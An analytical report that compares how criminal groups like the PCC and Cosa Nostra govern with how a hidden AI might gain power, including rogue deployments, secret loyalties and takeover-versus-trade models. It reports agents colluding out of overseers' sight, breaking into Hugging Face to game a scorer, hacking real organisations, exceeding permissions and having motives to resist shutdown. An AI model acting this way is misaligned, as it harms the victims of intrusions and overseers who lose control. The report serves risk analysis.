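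The financial threat may matter more to the PCC than to a gang that keeps its money in cash, because the PCC's launderers use investment funds and payment companies that need access to international banks. *US Warns Americans Over Ties to Brazil PCC and Comando Vermelho* (Lopez, 2026) reports that American citizens and residents also risk terrorism penalties for dealing with the PCC or Comando Vermelho. These penalties could in principle apply to a company that pays extortion money to keep its lorries moving, so the law might punish some of the gangs' victims. By September 2026 both groups were on terrorist lists in 14 countries, according to *PCC e CV entram em lista de grupos terroristas em 14 países* (DOL, 2026). Nobody has yet shown that the listings have reduced either group's income or ended its rule over any district.

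## Could an AI system gain hidden power by the same means?

A concealed AI is an AI system, or a group of its copies, that gains resources or influence for aims hidden from the people responsible for it. It would need a substitute for each thing that criminal organisations rely on to govern: an income, people who carry out orders, threats that others believe, services that others need, and officials who help them.

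Most of the evidence comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, and from AI companies' accounts of their own accidents. None of it mentions mafias or gangs, so the comparison with criminal rule is this report's inference. The nearest parallel is in Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), which compares a secretly loyal AI to a human spy.

### Earning enough to survive

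In 2024, METR described an early version of the idea, in which AI agents copy themselves from computer to computer and fund their operation through crime. An agent is an AI system that carries out long tasks by itself, using software tools. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) explains that such agents would have to earn money, obtain computing power, set up working copies of themselves and adapt when people tried to stop them. They would be more like online fraudsters than a mafia. Someone who loses money to a scam doesn't then live under the scammer's rules, so the agents wouldn't be governing anyone in Lessing's sense.

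*Self-Sovereign Agent* (2026) sets out the economics. An agent's expected revenue has to cover its running costs, and once its savings exceed the price of setting up a copy, it can make one. Let *r* be what each copy earns in a week, *c* what it costs to run, and *K* the cost of setting up another. Each copy can then pay for a new one after

*K* / (*r* − *c*) weeks

The figures below are invented. They assume that a copy costs 150 dollars a week to run and 500 dollars to set up.

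| Weekly revenue per copy, in dollars | Weeks to afford another copy | Copies after 50 weeks |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 10 | 32 |
| 175 | 20 | 4 |
| 160 | 50 | 2 |
| 150 | never | 1 |

A modest fall in revenue almost stops the growth. Copies that all sold the same thing would compete with one another, so their revenue would probably fall as they multiplied.

AI agents have a poor record of earning money. *Self-Sovereign Agent* cites one that published more than 2,000 blog posts and made about 200 dollars in a week. Testers told Claude Opus 4.7, a model made by the AI company Anthropic, to make as much money as possible with 5,000 dollars and four days of internet access. It made nothing in four attempts, according to 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* (2026). Another AI, running a shop in San Francisco, ordered 1,000 toilet seat covers for the staff bathroom and then put them on sale.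 These results date from the spring of 2026 or earlier, and stronger models have appeared since.

AI agents' ability to copy themselves has advanced faster than their ability to earn money. In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026), Palisade Research showed that agents could break into computers and install copies of themselves on them. A simulation based on the results produced 13,000 copies in twelve hours. The Decoder's *AI agents can now hack computers and copy themselves* points out that this is an upper limit, because the test computers had weak defences, the researchers told the agents which machines to attack, and the simulation assumed an endless supply of targets. The researchers also told the agents to copy themselves, so the test did not measure whether they would do it unprompted.

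### Inside four AI companies

An agent that already works inside an AI company has less need to earn money, because it can use the company's computers. In its first Frontier Risk Report, published in May 2026, METR examined whether such agents could start a rogue deployment, meaning a group of agents running without the knowledge or permission of the people responsible for them. METR studied the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and saw confidential information about how the companies used them.

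METR's *Progress Report* (2026) concludes that the agents plausibly had the ability and motive to start a very small rogue deployment, but could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation or made one that would survive a high-priority effort to shut it down. METR expected sturdier rogue deployments to become much more plausible within months.

The behavior served an ordinary goal, completing a task. Companies train agents to do this, often with limited computing power, and an agent that takes more than its share is more likely to succeed. METR found that agents facing hard tasks routinely deceived people or exceeded their permissions. But it knew of no agent that had taken extreme steps to gain lasting power outside artificial scenarios.

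A METR researcher also spent three weeks inside Anthropic playing a hostile Claude. He estimated that the company would catch such an agent within days, or at most weeks, because the agent would have to take many actions to achieve much. Anthropic's best internal models were also bad at planning. 80,000 Hours reports that they scored little better than chance at telling effective strategies from ineffective ones.

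A rogue deployment would operate inside a company's domain much as a gang operates inside a state's. But a company that finds one can cut off the computers it runs on, which stops every copy there at once. No government has that power over its residents. Even Rio's deadliest police raid did not dislodge the Comando Vermelho. The nearest a state has come is El Salvador's mass arrests, which took months. The company loses its advantage if copies are running on other people's computers, or if it depends on the agents too much to switch them off.

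### Who would carry out the orders?

A gang boss has to recruit, pay and discipline his men. A concealed AI could avoid much of that if other agents did what it asked. In July 2026, hundreds of agents at OpenAI did something similar.

OpenAI was testing several models on ExploitGym, a set of 898 exercises in breaking into software. Each agent was supposed to work alone, without internet access. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how agents instead began leaving messages for one another on a shared internal system and used that system to reach the internet. They then broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that they ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's main servers and read 956 stored secrets in OpenAI's own systems.

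OpenAI let two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, examine the agents' messages and reasoning. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) counts about 1,200 agents on the message board and more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week. About 700 agents joined the attack.

They were trying to cheat on a test. Many received exercises that nobody could solve, so they looked for ways to fool the automatic scorer. Within hours they worked out how to produce the answers, but they assumed that the scorer would also check how they got those answers. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn more about the scorer. OpenAI's version didn't check this, so the break-in gained them nothing.

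How the agents organised is more relevant to criminal rule than their aim. One agent, which had given itself a name beginning with PHASEONE, handed out hundreds of jobs, roughly a tenth of all the assignments on the board while it was active. Agents that took its jobs often passed parts of them on. Others worked as recruiters, looking for agents with little budget left and pressing them to try experiments that would probably ruin their own results but help "the collective". When one agent hesitated to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's system, another posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first went ahead.

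The PCC keeps files, holds hearings and controls access to protection in prison to get this kind of cooperation. METR attributes the agents' cooperation to a general inclination to help peers and an expectation that the shared research would be useful. Getting agents to obey in this way takes almost no effort, but an agent that takes orders from an unknown peer will also take them from an impostor. The agents also did not always cooperate. Some read the board, called the attack unethical and left, while others ignored requests to pause and got in one another's way. Still, more than 90 per cent of the 533 agents already using the board when the attack began soon joined in.

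The network depended entirely on test runs that OpenAI had started. Many of these runs ended early on 12 July, including those of every central coordinator METR had identified, and activity fell sharply. The agents passed some work to successors, but unlike the PCC, which refills its posts after arrests, they could not start new runs to replace those that had stopped.

The agents had been leaving messages since May, and a team at OpenAI noticed some of this that month. The people who handled a security incident in early July did not know how much it mattered. They rebuilt the shared system, which happened to wipe the board, and agents set up a new one almost immediately. The investigation that uncovered everything began only after an alert on 19 July. OpenAI then stopped the runs and locked away the main model. So these agents survived two months of inattention, which is much easier than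 surviving the determined shutdown METR had in mind. OpenAI adds that its usual monitoring, which was not running on these tests, would have raised the alarm more than a day before the break-in.

The disclosure led Anthropic to check 141,006 of its own test runs. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Claude models had broken into three real organisations. Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, but a set-up mistake had given them access. Opus 4.7 carried on after recognising that its target was real, while the newest of the three models stopped. Another tried several ways to get money for a phone number that it needed to open an account, but failed. Anthropic found no sign of a model pursuing a goal of its own. However, the two organisations that Anthropic managed to contact had not noticed the intrusions, which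 suggests that an agent's victims may be less likely than its developer to detect what it does.

Axios reports that Meta's models also hacked real systems during testing. None of these cases shows an AI trying to rule anyone. Even OpenAI's agents, which put great effort into fooling the scorer, "only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans", Redwood researcher Greenblatt (2026) writes in a summary of the joint investigation.

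### Threats and services

An AI that had broken into a hospital's or a bank's computers could do harm, and could demand something in return for not doing it. But a threat would reveal the break-in to the victim and give the police a place to start. An AI that provided a useful service could make people depend on it without alarming them.

Ajeya Cotra, a METR researcher who worked on the July investigation, describes how that dependence might grow. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, written in a personal capacity, Cotra (2026) predicts that by early 2027 agents will probably be able to maintain a covert rogue deployment inside an AI company. The rogue agents would then draw the company's newer, more capable models into their group. As the company handed over more of its work, the group could come to control the company's AI development. By then, governments and armies might rely on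 the same systems. Cotra calls this path plausible but doesn't claim it is likely.

The later steps resemble the symbiosis between the state and the PCC in São Paulo's prisons. A company that relied on its agents for most of its research would have a reason not to investigate them too closely. In 2026, OpenAI was still able to pause some training and hold back its largest planned training run after the break-in, despite considerable cost and delay. Such pauses will become more expensive and cause longer delays as companies give more work to agents.

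Computer security may be the service most open to abuse. The July agents found previously unknown software flaws, and companies will want such agents to guard their networks. An agent that could also let intruders in would be in the position of the mafiosi in Bandiera's model, who earn most when some thefts continue. An AI that sought more computing power or wider access might likewise benefit if the network it guarded was never fully secure. No one has reported an AI exploiting its role in this way.

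### An official with a hidden master

Mafias also get help from public officials. The AI equivalent is what Forethought calls a secret loyalty, in which an AI appears to serve the institution that uses it but works for somebody else, most likely an executive at the company that built it.

An executive would start by openly replacing the company's human developers with AI systems that follow the executive's orders, and would then tell those systems to make the next generation secretly loyal to the executive. Each generation would build that loyalty into the next, until a government or an army bought the resulting systems. In Forethought's most extreme case, military robots pass every safety test and later carry out a coup.

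A secretly loyal AI resembles an official working secretly for a gang much more than it resembles the gang itself. The anti-mafia officer in Provenzano's network was useful because of his post, and his colleagues cooperated with him because they thought he was on their side. Civil servants would follow the AI's instructions because their ministry had put it in charge. The hidden power would belong to the person the AI served, unless it was deceiving that person too.

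The AI version could be much more powerful because AI systems can be copied. A mafia has to bribe, frighten or befriend officials one at a time, and any of them may later testify. Copies of a few compromised AI systems could make up a whole workforce with the same loyalty. Forethought points out that even dictators need soldiers, civil servants and workers, who can refuse an order or go on strike, and an AI workforce would remove that limit. But identical copies share their weaknesses, so an auditor who found the loyalty in one copy would know to look for it in all of them.

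All of this requires AI far more capable than any that existed when Forethought published its analysis in April 2025, and institutions that have handed a lot of work to it. At that time, an executive would have needed many skilled people to build a secret loyalty into an AI system, and it would have been very hard to do this unnoticed. Detection methods may also improve. Forethought recommends outside audits, and it wants armies to buy AI from several suppliers so that no single company's systems control most of an army's force.

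### Can people obey a ruler they have never heard of?

The comparison with a mafia is weakest on secrecy. Shopkeepers pay Cosa Nostra because they know it exists and expect it to punish them if they refuse. An AI that nobody knew about could not threaten anyone or announce a rule.

It could still influence people. Suppose an AI prepares the reports that a manager uses to choose suppliers, and tilts them towards one firm. The manager buys from that firm but isn't obeying anybody. To command people, the AI would have to get them to act because they had received an order or knew of a rule. Secret punishments would not achieve that. If an AI quietly froze the bank account of everyone who criticised a certain company, its victims wouldn't learn to keep quiet until somebody noticed the pattern. People would then know that someone was enforcing a rule and would start looking for whoever it was.

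One reply is that the AI could give orders under a false identity. In the July case, agents took jobs from the PHASEONE agent, which they knew only by a name it had made up. But OpenAI concluded that its models were not careful enough about whom they worked with, and people are likely to be more suspicious of orders from a stranger. Provenzano's men also obeyed someone they almost never saw, but they already knew who he was and trusted his messengers.

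An AI posing as a new crime boss would start with no reputation, like the impostors who demand money in Cosa Nostra's name. It would have to punish people who refused until others believed its threats. By then its invented name would be notorious, and the police would be looking for the person behind it. The AI's only remaining secret would be that this person did not exist. It would face the same conflict between notoriety and secrecy as any mafia, although the police could not arrest it or offer it a shorter sentence for informing on others.

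The AI could also work through human agents. It might hire people online who never learned who their client was. They would do the work for money and could stop whenever they liked, so the AI could get tasks done but would have no power over anyone who didn't want the work. To rule people who had not agreed to anything, it would need to work through someone with authority over them, such as a gang boss, a company director or a minister.

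If that person knew what the AI was doing, he could expose it, as Buscetta exposed Cosa Nostra's commission. If he merely relied on an AI adviser he thought was honest, nobody could testify against it. He could still ignore its advice, though, so the AI would only be influencing him. But if he came to approve whatever it recommended without checking, the AI would in effect be giving orders to everyone below him, and they would obey because the orders carried his name.

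## Would a hidden AI leave the state in place, as criminal groups do?

An AI that gave orders through a minister would have little reason to abolish the ministry. Cosa Nostra profited from Sicily's town councils and did not want to close them, and the PCC has never tried to govern Brazil. Part of the reason for this restraint is that any ruler who lives off other people's work has reason to leave them something, because people who have lost everything produce very little.

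### What a stationary bandit takes

In *Dictatorship, Democracy, and Development*, Olson (1993) traces his theory of the stationary bandit to a book about Feng Yu-hsiang, a Chinese warlord of the 1920s. Feng taxed people heavily, but he also used his army to suppress bandits, including White Wolf's large band. Most people under Feng apparently preferred him to the bandits. A ruler who taxes the same people every year, as Feng did, collects more if he leaves them a reason to work.

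How large a share should he take? Suppose people produce 100 when they pay no tax, and produce less as the tax rate *t* rises:

output = 100(1 − *t*)

A ruler who lives on tax alone collects 100*t*(1 − *t*), or 100*t* − 100*t*². The slope of this sum with respect to the tax rate is 100 − 200*t*, which reaches zero at *t* = 0.5. He therefore takes 50 per cent, since a higher rate would shrink output so much that he collected less.

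Now suppose the ruler also owns farms and workshops that bring him a fifth of whatever the tax leaves. The tax leaves 100(1 − *t*)², so his total income is

100*t*(1 − *t*) + 20(1 − *t*)² = 20 + 60*t* − 80*t*²

This peaks where 60 − 160*t* = 0, at a tax rate of 37.5 per cent.

| Tax rate | Output | Income from tax alone | Income from tax and a fifth of the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100 | 0 | 20 |
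| 25% | 75 | 18.8 | 30 |
| 37.5% | 62.5 | 23.4 | 31.3 |
| 50% | 50 | 25 | 30 |
| 75% | 25 | 18.8 | 20 |

The ruler with farms taxes less because a high tax also reduces what his own farms earn. Olson used this reasoning to compare dictators with democratic majorities, whose members earn wages and profits and also benefit from taxes. He and Martin McGuire later proved in *The Economics of Autocracy and Majority Rule* (1996) that a majority with a large enough share of a country's earnings would redistribute no income to itself. In the example, a ruler who received half of the untaxed output would set the tax at zero. An AI that secretly owned shares in ordinary companies would likewise lose money if it damaged the economy.

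This restraint disappears if the ruler expects to fall soon. Olson points out that a ruler who cares only about the next year gains by seizing any asset worth more than the tax it would yield that year.

It also disappears if the ruler no longer needs what people produce. The ruler who lives on tax alone gets at most 25 by leaving people on the land. If he had machines that could produce 60 on the same land without them, he would lose at least 35 by letting them stay. Drago's *The Intelligence Curse* applies similar reasoning to modern states, which invest in their citizens because they tax them and because citizens can affect who stays in power. A state that got its income and soldiers from AI would have less need of its citizens' taxes and support.

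### Can self-interest restrain a superintelligence?

Thompson (2025), in *Some economics of artificial super intelligence*, uses Olson's theory to question whether a misaligned superintelligence would necessarily destroy humanity. Thompson, an economist who has also studied the mafia, imagines an AI that is far more capable than any human and gives no weight to human welfare. It wants to make paperclips, and people own the zinc it needs.

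In his model, the AI takes everything only if three protections fail together. People must be unable to punish it, they must have no rival AI to flee to that would take less, and the AI must care little about the future. Let *S* be what it gains by seizing everything this year, *s* what it can take in each later year, and *T* what it would collect every year by taxing people moderately. Let *δ* be the value it puts on next year's income as a share of this year's. With the other two protections gone, it prefers to tax when

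*δ*(*S* − *s*) ≥ *S* − *T*

Suppose taxing brings in 25 a year, as in Olson's example, while seizing the whole output brings in 50 once and then 5 a year from people who have lost the will to work. The AI prefers taxing if *δ* is at least 25/45, or about 0.56. Thompson expects a superintelligence to be much more patient than that, since it has no natural lifespan.

Thompson also considers an AI that has only one chance to take anything. People could refuse to produce more than they need to survive unless the AI paid them in advance, because it can't steal zinc that nobody has mined. He borrows this idea from research on how people in west central Africa traded with bandits before colonial rule.

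The model's main weakness is its assumption that the AI values human output. If the AI's own machines could produce 30 a year from what it seized, it would get 50 at once and 30 in every later year, which is better than 25 a year however patient it is. A patient AI might even be more dangerous, because it would have more reason to invest in machines that could replace people.

Thompson's answer, given mostly in a footnote, is comparative advantage. Even if the AI were better than people at mining zinc, its computing time might be worth more on other work, so it could gain by leaving the mining to people. But this ignores the land and energy people need to live. If a miner produces $10 of zinc a day and uses land and energy from which the AI could produce $15 of goods, the AI does better without the miner. Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, are optimistic about trade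 between people and AI, but they accept that it could fail this way if AIs ran short of something people need to live, such as energy.

Thompson also sets a low standard for avoiding catastrophe. His superintelligence may tax people forever and give them nothing in return, or even enslave them. If it enslaves them, he expects it to provide food, health care and education as long as these increase their output. If an AI needs nothing from people but harms them as a side effect, he suggests that they bribe it, but he doesn't explain what they could offer.

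### Trade or takeover?

Other writers argue that an AI surrounded by other powers would usually do better to trade than to attempt a takeover, which could fail and destroy much of what it wanted. *Consider granting AIs freedom* (Barnett, 2024) proposes giving AIs legal freedoms so they can pursue their goals openly and have less reason to deceive people.

Salib and Goldstein explain why current law makes this difficult. An AI is its developer's property, and a developer that finds its AI has the wrong goals will want to retrain it or switch it off. This gives the AI a reason to resist, and each side does best by disabling the other first. Threats of further punishment add little because the AI already expects to be switched off. If the AI could own property and enforce contracts, both sides would gain from continued trade and lose by fighting.

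In a standard model of war, *p* is the AI's chance of winning control of all resources, and *d* is the share of them that the war would destroy. War is then worth *p*(1 − *d*) to the AI, and people can keep the peace by letting it have slightly more than that.

| AI's chance of winning | Share destroyed by war | Value of war to the AI | Most that people can keep in peace |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 20% | 8% | 92% |
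| 50% | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| 90% | 20% | 72% | 28% |
| 99% | 2% | 97% | 3% |

Peace is possible in every row, but people have to give up more to keep it as the AI becomes stronger. They may also be unable to rely on the terms. Goldstein's *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* argues that rapid growth in AI abilities would make promises hard to trust. An AI that accepted 8 per cent when it was weak could demand 72 per cent a few years later. People who foresaw this might attack early, and the AI might strike first if it expected them to. The two sides might also disagree about the AI's chance of winning, since its strength is hard to measure. If the AI is hidden, people can't offer it terms.

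Assadi, in *The case for AI property rights*, thinks peace could last even after human labour had lost all its value. He compares this to Alaska, whose wealth he puts at roughly 1 trillion dollars. The other 49 American states could change the law to seize it, and would win a war over it, but people elsewhere would fear that their own property was next, and many would stop working and investing. An AI that expected newer models to make it obsolete would have a similar reason to protect the property of obsolete humans.

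In AXRP's *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights* (2026), host Daniel Filan objects that AIs could draw a line between those who still produce something and those who don't. Assadi replies that AIs that are useful now may later fall on the wrong side of that line. His reply holds only if those AIs expect to become obsolete and can't upgrade themselves. Assadi is chief of staff at Mechanize, which sells training environments to AI developers, so he has a professional interest in AI progress.

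Critics of the trade argument reply that it applies only to an AI too weak to win. Such an AI might obey the law for years while gaining money and trust, then take over once it was safe to. The defenders concede much of this. Assadi accepts that his argument fails if one AI overtakes everyone else, or if AIs coordinate so well that they need not fear one another. Salib and Goldstein accept that an AI strong enough to win at almost no cost, with nothing to gain from human labour, would have no reason to cooperate.

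The remaining disagreement is largely about whether AI will reach that point, and how suddenly. In January 2026 Assadi put the chance of an explosive, self-sustaining improvement in AI software at 5 to 10 per cent. Without one, he expects many different AIs to join the existing economy and come to depend on its laws. Salib and Goldstein want to slow the approach to that point by denying AIs any right to improve or copy themselves without oversight, or to keep their abilities private. A concealed AI would already be keeping its abilities private, so it could not join their bargain without revealing itself.

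### Why gangs stop short of the state

The most obvious reason criminal groups don't try to replace the state is that they would lose. Even the Comando Vermelho, which has kept control of its favelas through repeated police raids, could not defeat the Brazilian army. An AI would be in the same position today. METR found that rogue agents could not survive a determined shutdown, which suggests they are still far from being able to defeat a government. But this restraint depends only on relative strength, so it would end if an AI became strong enough to win.

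A criminal group would also struggle to administer a country. The PCC has about 30,000 members, while Brazil has more than 200 million people who need schools, hospitals and pensions. An AI might eventually overcome the staff shortage by running many copies of itself, but people and other AIs would still change their behaviour in response to its decisions. *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* (2026) argues that these responses cause one-sided control to undermine itself, and that greater scale is unlikely to solve the problem. However, human governments face the same difficulty and still manage to rule.

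An AI could avoid much of this work by leaving officials in place and controlling only the decisions it cared about. Conquerors have often done something similar. Assadi notes that the British did not confiscate all property in India, where some royal houses kept their lands until 1948. Even a very powerful AI might therefore keep the state because governing is difficult, but people might not remain in control of it.

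Traffickers also profit from prohibition. The ban on cocaine keeps lawful companies out of the trade, and the legal sale of marijuana in the United States cut into Mexican groups' income. Prohibition would help an AI in this way only while its income came from crime. An AI that could earn money from ordinary work would gain from being legal, because it could stop spending effort on hiding. The main exception is that it might benefit from laws that restricted rival AIs.

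Finally, criminal groups rely on things the state maintains. The PCC ships cocaine through the port of Santos and puts money into investment funds that depend on courts and a stable currency. An AI relies even more heavily on human work, since it needs data centres, electricity, new chips and repair crews. Salib and Goldstein suggest using this dependence by preparing an emergency system that could cripple production of the most advanced AI chips. Doing so would greatly harm AIs but do little harm to most people, so the threat might deter AIs from attacking.

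This is probably the strongest of the four restraints, and it should last until machines can build and repair all of this without human help, though nobody knows when that will be. But the engineers an AI needs could do their work without a free government. The AI could take control of the state and keep the power stations running, much as some Mexican cartels choose a mayor and leave the town's services in place.

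### How an AI differs from a gang

Criminals who expect to be dead or in prison soon have little reason to be patient. An AI can survive in backups, which should make it more patient, but its developer may replace it with a newer model within months. If it expects replacement to end its influence, it has the same reason as Olson's insecure ruler to take what it can now. It would have less reason to hurry if it expected its successor to share its goals, or if it had hidden a copy elsewhere.

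An AI also faces no prison sentence, so conditional repression would be harder to apply to it. If a developer deletes every rogue AI it finds, stealing a little computing time brings the same penalty as attacking a hospital. The penalty then gives the AI no reason for restraint, although the attack would be easier to notice. A developer could promise to treat less harmful AIs more gently, but this would work only if the AI believed the promise.

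Copies of an AI may be more loyal to one another than gang members are. Family ties discourage 'Ndrangheta members from testifying, and copies have even more in common than brothers do. Salib and Goldstein warn that if copies can easily act together, legal rights may no longer give them enough reason to keep the peace. But two copies can have the same goals and still not trust each other. Assadi points out that neural networks are opaque even to themselves, so one copy could not simply inspect another to find out whether it would keep a promise. Copies may also want different things if each cares about its own task. In the July attack, some of the OpenAI agents got in one another's way, and others refused to join.

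The most important difference between gangs and AI may be how fast they can grow. Mexican cartels have to recruit constantly just to replace their losses. An AI can copy itself as fast as it finds computers to run on, and a new version may be much more capable than the last. A government that tolerates a gang for a year will usually face a similar gang at the end of it, but it can't assume this about an AI. States and gangs have coexisted for years in symbiosis, but a similar arrangement with an AI could break down much faster.

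A conflict with an AI might also be harder to contain. Rival gangs in Medellín recognised borders between their neighbourhoods, and countries at war have sometimes stopped at a coastline or agreed to spare civilians. Goldstein points out that AIs may have no cities, civilians or territory, so the two sides would have fewer obvious limits to observe.

### What quiet behaviour can show

Suppose investigators suspect that a hidden AI is at work. They think there is a 40 per cent chance that it wants only a little computing power, a 40 per cent chance that it is waiting until it can take over, and a 20 per cent chance that it is reckless and will soon attack something. A year passes without an attack. If a reckless AI would certainly have attacked by then, they can rule it out, and the other two possibilities rise to 50 per cent each. The investigators are now more worried about a patient takeover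 than they were a year ago, because a patient AI would have stayed quiet, as would one with modest aims.

The fact that an AI is hiding also doesn't settle whether it would leave the state in place. If Salib and Goldstein are right about current law, an AI with modest but unwanted goals would also hide, because a developer that discovered those goals would retrain it or switch it off.

Investigators could learn more from what the AI does with its resources. An AI that copied itself to outside computers, or tried to secure its own supply of chips and electricity, would be reducing its dependence on people, which is one of the main reasons to leave the state in place. But an AI that only wanted to avoid deletion might take some of the same steps.

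They could also give the AI what looked like a safe opportunity to seize power. If it took the opportunity, they would have strong evidence of its aims. If it didn't, it might have modest aims, or it might have recognised the test.
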